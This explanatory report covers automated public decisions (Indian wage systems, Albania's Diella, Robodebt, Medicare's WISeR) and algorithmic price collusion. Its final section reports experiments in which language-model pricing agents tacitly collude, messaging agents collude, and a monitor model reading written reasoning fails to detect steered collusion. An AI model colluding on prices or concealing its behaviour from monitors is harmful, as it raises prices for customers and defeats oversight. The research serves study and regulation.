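Bihar had first tried a gentler reform, telling district officials to top up any village account that fell below 100,000 rupees, but they did not comply. After the automatic system began, village officials went on strike for two weeks, and officials lobbied the state to abandon it. Figures at the time showed lower spending and late payments, so officials could argue that the new requirements were destroying the scheme. The household survey that pointed to theft instead was not yet finished. Bihar ended the reform in April 2013, after seven months.

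Local officials in Andhra Pradesh tried to influence the choice of paying agents. They also passed complaints about the smartcards to their superiors, but passed on praise much less often. The state nearly scrapped the cards in 2013. It kept them partly because the researchers could show that 90 per cent of the scheme's workers exposed to the cards preferred them.

In both states, the officials whom the software had shut out of individual payments fought its deployment and did not need to tamper with it. They won in Bihar, but the central government, which stood to save money, then used the trial's results to justify a similar system nationwide. Banerjee and colleagues find that the national system lowered wage spending by 19 per cent and that the reduction persisted for several years, which suggests that officials did not find a way around it. They had no household survey for this period,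 so they infer from the Bihar trial that the savings came from less theft rather than less work. Here the government's wish to spend less happened to coincide with stopping theft, unlike in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed unlawful debts from people on benefits.

### Diella and the promise of clean tenders

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system represented by an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, would join his cabinet with responsibility for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. In a speech to parliament later that month, the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

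Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that answered citizens' questions on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft's help. According to anticor.world (2025), the agency built it on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. AKSHI also runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, and Tirana Times describes it as an office under the prime minister's authority.

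Accounts of Diella's new role differed from the start. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described a system that would assess each bid independently and objectively. Anticor.world said it would also choose the winner of every public tender. Rama said it would help ensure that "public tenders will be 100% free of corruption", AP reported.

Almost a year later, none of this had visibly happened. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an investigation into the system and the agency behind it by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. In August 2026, Diella was still expected to work on tenders "eventually". The government had promised that people would be able to audit Diella's decisions, but had not fully explained how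 it would oversee tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that the chatbot had become an autonomous decision-maker.

Diella does not yet show whether an AI system can reduce corruption in procurement, because nobody can compare tenders decided with the system and without it. Albania has so far only appointed Diella and promised cleaner procurement. In India, smartcards changed who received money, and economists could measure the change.

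### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) accused eight people of rigging AKSHI's tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest, while two businessmen escaped it.

Prosecutors allege that the two businessmen led a criminal group and that the agency's leaders helped steer contracts to favoured companies, partly by setting unlawful criteria. They also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. A technology entrepreneur had filed appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. According to *OCCRP*, 24 Ore's Albanian summary of the investigation, men in a car with a police siren seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless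 he withdrew the appeals. Prosecutors suspect the same group of organising the kidnapping, and they are investigating the deputy head of Tirana's police for possible collusion.

The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The agency's deputy left house arrest on 24 March 2026, but the director was still under house arrest the next day, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*. According to a more recent report, Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, the director attended the prosecutors' office under an obligation to report there. French police have arrested one of the two technology company owners charged in the case. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's leaders but had not indicted anyone,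 and no court had convicted any of the accused.

These are allegations about the agency's contracts, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. None of the reports on the case offers evidence that anyone has used Diella for irregularities, which would have been difficult while it had no known part in awarding contracts. But the case does raise doubts about the people who would have controlled Diella if it had taken on that role.

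### Who could change the rules, and who could check

Enriques and Zetzsche's question about conflicts of interest applies to all three systems.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Bihar | Diella, as promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system automates | Checking a worker's identity before payment | Releasing wages once a council enters workers' names | Assessing bids for public contracts |
| Who can alter the rules | Senior state officials | Senior state officials | AKSHI, under the prime minister's authority |
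| Who can check the results | Workers, who know what they received | Auditors, who can look for the people named | Not yet settled; the government promises audits |

In both Indian states, the people who set the rules ranked well above those suspected of stealing and wanted the theft to stop. In Albania, prosecutors suspect, among others, the head of the agency that built the system and would run it. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government quoted by 24 Ore, thinks the main question is who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity. Alfa Press' *New York Times*, which relays an American report on the case, raises the possibility that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption.

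A dishonest official might be able to rig a tender without changing the program. The Indian systems decided questions that had a correct answer, such as whether a fingerprint matched a card, but scoring a tender means combining price, quality and experience, and somebody must first decide how much each counts. Suppose an agency wants office software and awards up to 60 points for price. Firm A bids €1.2 million and gets 50 points, while firm B bids €1 million and gets 60. An official who favours A adds 40 points for a certificate that only A holds. A now wins by 90 to 60, and a program that applies the scoring rules correctly will produce that result every time. By the counterfactual test, the official's interest decided the tender, because without it the certificate would not have counted and B would have won.

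The methods that prosecutors describe at AKSHI, unlawful criteria and threats against rivals, would change what reaches the evaluator, whether the evaluator is a committee or a computer. A machine might make the fraud harder to challenge, since a losing bidder could no longer accuse the evaluator of taking a bribe. It could also help, for example by comparing thousands of past tenders and flagging criteria that only one company could meet. But somebody would have to be free to act on the warning, preferably someone outside the agency that wrote the criteria.

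Albania's anti-corruption prosecutor, SPAK, has recently arrested people including a former president and the mayor of Tirana, Koha reports. One academic quoted by Alfa Press credits the government with not interfering in the AKSHI case and takes the exposure of the agency's leaders as a sign that the state accepts it has a problem. If he is right, the credit belongs to human prosecutors with legal powers and some independence from the agency, as it does in Bihar to auditors who could go to a village and ask for a worker by name.

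In procurement, the nearest equivalent of the worker who knows that her wages are missing is the losing bidder. Taxpayers lose a little on each rigged contract and rarely notice, but a losing bidder has a reason to complain and understands the market well enough to recognise a criterion written for a rival. The kidnapped entrepreneur had made such complaints, and prosecutors believe his kidnappers wanted to stop the complaints.

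## Savings targets in automated public decisions: Robodebt and WISeR

Australia's government, like India's, expected automation to save money. It automated the search for people who had been overpaid benefits, but many of those it pursued owed nothing. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the trade publication Mortgage Business, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

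### From a tax record to a debt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their entitlement depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, suspected that many people were under-reporting their income. It could compare their reports with tax records, but those showed only annual earnings.

DHS officials proposed to estimate fortnightly earnings by averaging annual earnings. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the method. The system divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to show that the original report was right, and demanded repayment from anyone who did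 not.

Suppose a fruit packer earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work and lives on benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The system averages the A$26,000 on her tax record to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in every fortnight on benefits. If her benefit was A$600 a fortnight and should fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (invented rates), the system calculates that DHS overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, a total debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

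Averaging also understates her earnings by the same A$1,000 a fortnight in the months she worked. But she claimed no benefits in those months, so this error doesn't reduce her debt.

The annual total also cannot distinguish her from people who did conceal earnings. All three people below earned A$26,000 in the year, spent 13 fortnights on benefits and reported no earnings for those fortnights.

| | Real earnings while on benefits | Earnings the system infers | Error |
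|---|---|---|---|
| Packer who worked only before claiming | A$0 | A$13,000 | A$13,000 too high |
| Clerk who worked all year and hid it | A$13,000 | A$13,000 | None |
| Driver who worked only while claiming and hid it | A$26,000 | A$13,000 | A$13,000 too low |

An officer with a recipient's payslips could tell the three cases apart in minutes. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for work done years before, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. In 2016 Parliament also abolished what had in effect been a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended restoring the limit.

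### Why nobody inside looked for the error

The Australian government budgeted for savings from Robodebt before the system had identified any debts. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the 2015 budget included a package of welfare measures that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Officials had earlier briefed Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, on the Department of Human Services proposal. According to Royal Commission findings summarised by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the briefing linked averaging and the move online to 866,857 planned interventions and savings of about A$1 billion.

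Checking that many cases by hand, at an hour each, would take about 500 officers one year. The forecast therefore depended on skipping most of the checks, and TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* describes a system that ran with little to no human oversight.

False debts helped DHS meet the forecast just as well as real ones. A manager who restored the payslip checks would have had to pay for more staff, and would have had less money to recover whenever the checks cleared someone like the packer. Checks could sometimes have raised more money, as with the driver in the table, but DHS could count a debt against him without them. When DHS didn't check, recipients bore the cost.

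Recipients had a strong reason to look for the error, and they knew what they had earned, just as workers in Andhra Pradesh knew what they had been paid. But their word was not enough, and the debt stood if they could not find evidence of their earnings.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn official decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal struck down averaging in numerous first-tier decisions, yet the scheme stayed in place. A successful appeal corrected one recipient's debt, but DHS could keep using the same formula for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing such first-tier decisions and bringing the legally important ones to senior officials' attention.

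The inquiry also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind their savings estimates and give them to the finance department to test. An outsider testing the Robodebt estimate might have asked how many of the expected debts belonged to people with irregular work.

### How officials handled the legal warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had obtained legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Royal Commission found that the briefing for Morrison said averaging would need new legislation and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

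The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing that proposal. He told them the system would not use averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. The ministers on the committee had little chance of noticing, because they worked mainly from short summaries and the proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio alone.

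Public criticism grew during 2016, and DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how it dealt with recipients. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had accepted DHS's assurance in 2015 that it would not use averaging, but later discovered that it did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman instead of explaining this. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it.

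Robodebt continued for another two and a half years, until the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. By then, according to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The A$1.73 billion total is larger because it also includes unpaid debts.

In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to refund more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, TRT World reports. Lawyers reopened the settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion,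 which exceeds the A$1.7 billion it had hoped to save but includes money it should never have collected. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the dispute was not fully resolved.

### A blunder or a motive?

In his 2021 ruling on the first settlement, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up.

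The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes him with approval, and many of its findings support him. It attributes Withnell's conduct partly to his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law and their failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. It cleared four of the six people it investigated, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison wanted to proceed without new legislation. He denied saying so, and the DHS and Social Services officials who gave evidence to the later investigation said they had not heard him say it.

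Its findings against Withnell and Wilson are harder to reconcile with a mistake, because an official who believes a method is harmless has no need to hide it from the department that objects to it. The investigators made these findings on the balance of probabilities. They referred neither official for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

They also describe how Malisa Golightly, a senior DHS official, pushed her staff to deliver the program within unrealistic deadlines and early cost predictions, despite concerns that called for independent legal advice. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, writes in her preface of the lengths to which officials would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" (quoted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

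The savings target probably shaped the system, even if ignorance explains why some officials saw nothing wrong with it. The counterfactual test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the savings had mattered less. DHS could have used averages only to choose which records its staff should check, but that would have been slower and produced fewer debts, and officials could not have promised 866,857 interventions. Nothing in the findings suggests that anyone set out to charge people who owed nothing, or that any official took money for themselves.

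The savings target worked more as an incentive than as a personal motive. Different managers with the same deadline and forecast might have made the same choice, and no minister had to ask them to break the law. By 2017 some officials also had an interest in defending what their departments had already done, which may explain the treatment of the Ombudsman better than the savings target does.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in 2024 not to act on the Robodebt Royal Commission's six referrals. It reopened them only after an independent inspector found that its commissioner had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

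### Paying companies for care that Medicare does not buy

Robodebt's savings target was a budget expectation, but the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has written a similar interest in savings into contracts. CMS runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 or with disabilities. Traditional Medicare used to pay for most treatment without prior approval. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. In six states, each assigned to a different technology company, the companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

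A doctor must either ask the company for approval before treating the patient or send the medical records afterwards, in which case Medicare withholds payment until the company has reviewed them. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company should normally answer an advance request within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. Software may approve a request, but the company can't refuse one on medical grounds until one of its clinicians has reviewed it.

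The company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, it earns

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area receives the treatment. For a claim reviewed after treatment, CMS instead uses the spending that the refusal averted. The discount is the share of claims for the same treatment in that state that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the company is not paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 per cent, depending on measures that include accuracy and speed.

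If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount 10 per cent, the company earns $450 for a refusal with the best quality score and $405 with the worst. A poor score therefore reduces its payments by at most a tenth, while approving a request earns it nothing.

### Safeguards against wrongful refusals

CMS has tried to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. If the company then approves the treatment, or the doctor wins a formal appeal, CMS withholds or takes back the company's payment. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company also bears the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. CMS audits decisions and can expel a company that performs badly.

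These rules work well when doctors persist. Suppose software can approve a request at no cost, a clinician's review costs the company $30, and a refusal that stands earns it $450. If the company wrongly refuses a treatment and the doctor resubmits and wins, the company has paid for two reviews and lost $60. If the doctor gives up, the company has paid for one review and gained $420. Wrongful refusals would be profitable on average if more than one doctor in eight gave up, ignoring the damage to the company's quality score and the risk of expulsion.

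A doctor can appeal against a refusal of advance approval only after providing the treatment, billing Medicare and having the claim denied. Formal appeals therefore do not help a patient who goes without the treatment. As in Robodebt, the saving remains if the affected person does nothing.

### The case for WISeR and the case against

Doctors in traditional Medicare also have a financial interest, because the program pays them for each treatment, and the government argues that some exploit this. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports a warning from the health department's inspector general that spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700 per cent in two years, raising concerns about fraud. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, said the aim was to give patients the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". A reviewer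 who gains from refusals might counteract the doctor's incentive to overtreat. CMS also says that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules.

Refusing requests may do little about the largest part of the problem, though. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR treatments in 2024, according to figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that spending on them grew largely because prices rose. Reviewing requests does not directly affect prices. CMS has addressed those separately by standardising what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

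Critics object mainly to the 25 per cent. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* warned before the trial began that paying for refusals increases the risk that financial pressure will override human oversight. Others doubt that the clinicians, who work for the company that profits from refusals, are much of a check. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes concern about automation bias, the tendency of busy people to accept a computer's recommendation.

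Doctors and patients have reported long delays. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, a urologist in training tells Seattle Times reporter Fu that several of her patients were refused nerve stimulators for incontinence. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, relays a Washington Post investigation in which companies and officials estimated that reviewers approved about 62 per cent of requests in Texas at the first attempt. The estimate does not show how many of the other 38 per cent were for unnecessary treatments, lacked paperwork or were wrongly refused.

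The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records and found that the agency had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans within three months. TechTarget reports that the requests concerned slow responses, technical failures and poor communication. CMS had launched the program about six months after announcing it, so haste, rather than greed, could explain many of these problems. But a delay that discourages a doctor from resubmitting also protects the company's payment.

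The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In June a House committee voted to bar CMS from spending federal money on the program, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), but a committee vote does not by itself stop the program.

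### What the first six months can reveal

The best early evidence comes from a study by the health economists Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared how treatment changed after January 2026 in the six WISeR states with how it changed elsewhere. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to their earlier level, and the other WISeR treatments by 19.5 per cent. According to TechTarget, the researchers found no significant change in services that did not require approval, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

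WISeR seems to reduce treatment, but Neprash says nobody yet knows whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Under the payment formula, a company earns the same for refusing a necessary injection as for refusing a useless one, as long as nobody overturns the refusal.

The fall in treatment does not show whether the companies' pay caused it. Requiring approval might discourage doctors even if CMS paid the companies a flat fee, and no state in the trial uses a flat fee that would allow a comparison. The 25 per cent rate is the same everywhere, but the amount a company can earn from a refusal depends on the treatment's price. At the 2024 average of $21,200 for a skin substitute, a refusal could have earned a company as much as $5,300, far more than refusing a cheap injection. If pay influences the decisions, wrongful refusals should be more common for expensive treatments than for cheap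 ones of similar medical complexity, and CMS could look for that pattern in its audits.

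## Pricing algorithms: how a profit goal can raise prices without an agreement

CMS wrote a payment formula that rewards WISeR's companies for refusals, but pricing software usually just has the ordinary business goal of making as much profit as possible. Its owner sets that goal and lets the software change prices at any time. Economists and regulators worry that software with this goal may charge what a cartel would charge, even if no seller has ever spoken to a rival.

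Sellers who agree to keep prices high are colluding, and competition law penalises the agreement. Sellers sometimes reach the same prices just by watching and responding to each other's moves. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is largely legal. Algorithmic collusion occurs when learning software sets prices above the competitive level although nobody designed it to.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

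Most of the experiments use the same simple market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 a unit to make. In each period both set a price, and 100 shoppers divide themselves between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, the 2 is the appeal of each product, and the 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to shoppers. The final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

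*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives two benchmarks from this formula. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. Each firm's best margin is 0.25 divided by the share of shoppers who do not buy from it, which is 52.9 per cent, so the margin is $0.473 and the price is $1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would keep the sale when a customer switched from one to the other. Its best margin is therefore 0.25 divided by the share who buy from neither, which is 27 per cent, so the margin is $0.925 and the price is $1.925.

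| | Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 each | 47.1 each | 22.30 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 each | 36.5 each | 33.75 each |
| Firm 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 and 1.925 | 62.4 and 21.6 | 41.17 and 19.99 |

The third row shows why high prices are hard to keep. Firm 1 can raise its profit from 33.75 to 41.17 by cutting its price to about $1.66, and firm 2 has the same incentive. But if the cut leads both firms to return to the competitive price, firm 1 gains 7.42 once and then loses 11.45 in every later period. If the fall in prices were permanent, undercutting would pay only for a firm that valued a dollar of next period's profit at less than about 39 cents today.

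Researchers measure collusion by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. If a firm would earn 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under full collusion, but earns 27.36, its profit gain is (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44.

### Algorithms that punished undercutting

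The economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors put learning algorithms into this market in 2020. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn, now and later, given recent prices. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the algorithms held prices above the competitive level through what looked like rewards and punishments. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and the punishment faded over several periods. An algorithm that has gone through this often enough estimates low earnings from undercutting, much as the arithmetic above would suggest.

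Q-learning needs long, costly training, and a competitor can easily exploit it. Later work cited by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) in *How language model agents reshape price competition* found that the outcome also depended on how much the algorithms experimented and whether both sellers used the same one. Bichler and colleagues also paired seven other standard algorithms in a market for identical goods. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended near the competitive level, though some pairs took hundreds of thousands of periods or more to get there.

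Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. As Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped a station that adopted it alone, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. But Assad's team had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and could not tell from the data whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or their makers had designed them to follow rivals.

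### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models don't need the long training, because they can already handle a wide range of tasks. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI in pricing. They tested such models by having GPT-4 set prices for each of two competing firms over 300 periods. In each period the model received its costs, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written the period before. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its competitor was also a machine.

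Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated this goal and added that the model should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, prices settled above the competitive level, but the first version led to much higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Neither version mentioned collusion or retaliation. Models given the first version already knew that a lower price sells more, since they answered correctly when asked.

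Models given the first version wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the next price again. On average the price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly margin. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The effect is small, and the procedure also erased the model's other notes, but the experiment shows that the text influenced the price. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much later model. Their models could not send messages. In a simulated vending business, models that could send messages used them to collude.

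Garra repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. In the runs that used dollar prices like those above, seven for each version, the repeated profit goal led to an average price of 1.730, while the version that mentioned undercutting led to 1.398, which is below the competitive price. A merchant could write either sentence without suspecting that it would affect what customers pay.

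### Telling the software not to collude

An owner worried about collusion might forbid it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper that calls for testing such software before firms may use it, tried this and several other instructions. Most of its experiments used two copies of a small DeepSeek model, with 20 runs for each instruction. It also ran some of them on GPT-5.4. The margins in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

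| Model and instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek: maximise profit | 1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.442 ± 0.136 |
| The same, told that the government monitors its behaviour | 1.619 ± 0.080 | 0.278 ± 0.179 |
| The same, told to avoid collusion | 1.900 ± 0.183 | 0.188 ± 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4: maximise profit | 1.554 ± 0.068 | 0.202 ± 0.160 |
| The same, told to avoid collusion | 1.474 ± 0.015 | 0.000 ± 0.041 |

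With the plain profit instruction, the small model set prices almost halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The warning about monitoring seems to have helped a little, but the intervals overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance. When the researchers instead told the model that the government was monitoring its thoughts, the profit gain was 0.439, almost the same as without a warning.

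In the third row, the ban on collusion backfired for customers, who paid nearly as much as a monopolist would charge, even though the fall in profit gain from 0.442 to 0.188 could suggest that the ban worked. Two firms that both charged a steady 1.900 would have had a profit gain of almost 1. These firms earned far less, which suggests erratic pricing rather than restraint or a successful cartel. The paper likewise concludes that the extra instruction made the model less rational, leaving both firms and customers worse off.

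GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction not to collude almost perfectly, and its average price fell to within a tenth of a cent of the competitive level. The paper's claim that tacit collusion persists when people forbid it therefore holds, at best, for the weaker model. GPT-5.4 still priced above the competitive level when nobody mentioned collusion, so an owner who wanted competitive prices had to know to forbid it.

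The reasoning that such models write before they choose a price may not show an investigator whether they are colluding. In the position paper, researchers altered the small model's internal calculations while it generated text, pushing it towards competition or towards collusion. The profit gain ranged from 0.013 to 0.781, but another copy of the model, reading the written reasoning, put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. Six other models also failed to track the change. A shop would not normally tamper with its software in this way. Still, although the experiments by Fish and colleagues show that a model's notes can affect its prices, the notes may leave out much of what determines those prices.

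Changing the reward may keep prices down better than changing the wording of the instructions. Garra subtracted a penalty from the profits reported to the model whenever prices stayed above the competitive level, without telling it the rule. Under the wording that had produced an average price of 1.730, the penalty lowered the average to 1.508, compared with 1.582 for a warning alone. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level had an even stronger effect. Garra ran each combination seven times and calls the results exploratory. In the position paper, fines hardly changed the outcome, but another language model set them, with instructions to fine the firms as little as possible.

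### Why such collusion often breaks down

Collusion is most likely between two identical sellers in a simple market, but real competitors differ from one another. Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 models to vary these differences one at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one told to care only about short-term profit | 10% |
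| Two with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| A language model against a Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger model against a smaller one | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The gains and losses from undercutting explain the second row. A seller that ignores the future takes the 41.17 because later consequences do not deter it. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably notice a price cut, so it cannot punish one. Differences in ability between models did not help customers, however, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

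How an owner connects a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that models could sustain high prices when they received the raw history of rival prices and chose one price each period. When the models instead received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, the prices of two such sellers moved towards the competitive level. An owner might choose the second arrangement because it needs fewer calls to an expensive model, and an auditor who read only the instructions would not know which arrangement the owner had chosen.

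A shared supplier could remove such differences, which competition between owners might otherwise preserve. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two sellers the same strategic instructions and had another language model revise them after each round of trading. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, although total profit had not changed significantly. The revised instructions included keeping stable discounts relative to the rival and avoiding identical prices. Tian had forbidden the revising model to use the instructions to pass secret messages. A vendor that tuned one set of instructions for many competing clients could produce similar results without any client asking for them.

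### RealPage and landlords' shared data

RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that its software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. They also alleged that the software's features encouraged landlords to accept its recommendations and discouraged them from lowering rents, and that RealPage had unlawfully monopolised the market for such software.

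The landlords' alleged conduct differed from the firms' conduct in the laboratory markets, where each firm saw its rival's public prices but kept its own sales private. Landlords signed contracts with a common supplier and gave it information they would not normally show a competitor, so prosecutors could point to something people had done together. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* therefore treats pooled private data as a kind of collusion that existing law can reach, unlike two separate programs that settle on high prices.

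Under the settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents. It could still train its models on such data if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

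Keppo and colleagues regard their data experiment as support for the theory behind the case, since prices fell when one seller had less information. The support is indirect because they varied access to competitors' past prices, whereas the lawsuit concerned a vendor that gathered private leases from many landlords. The settlement also would not affect software that relies only on public prices, the only information about rivals that the models received in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

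Two states also passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 makes it easier to bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy, and New York prohibited software that coordinates rents among landlords by pooling their data. Such laws suit a case like RealPage, in which rivals share a service built for pricing, better than one in which two shops separately rent the same general-purpose language model and never exchange data.

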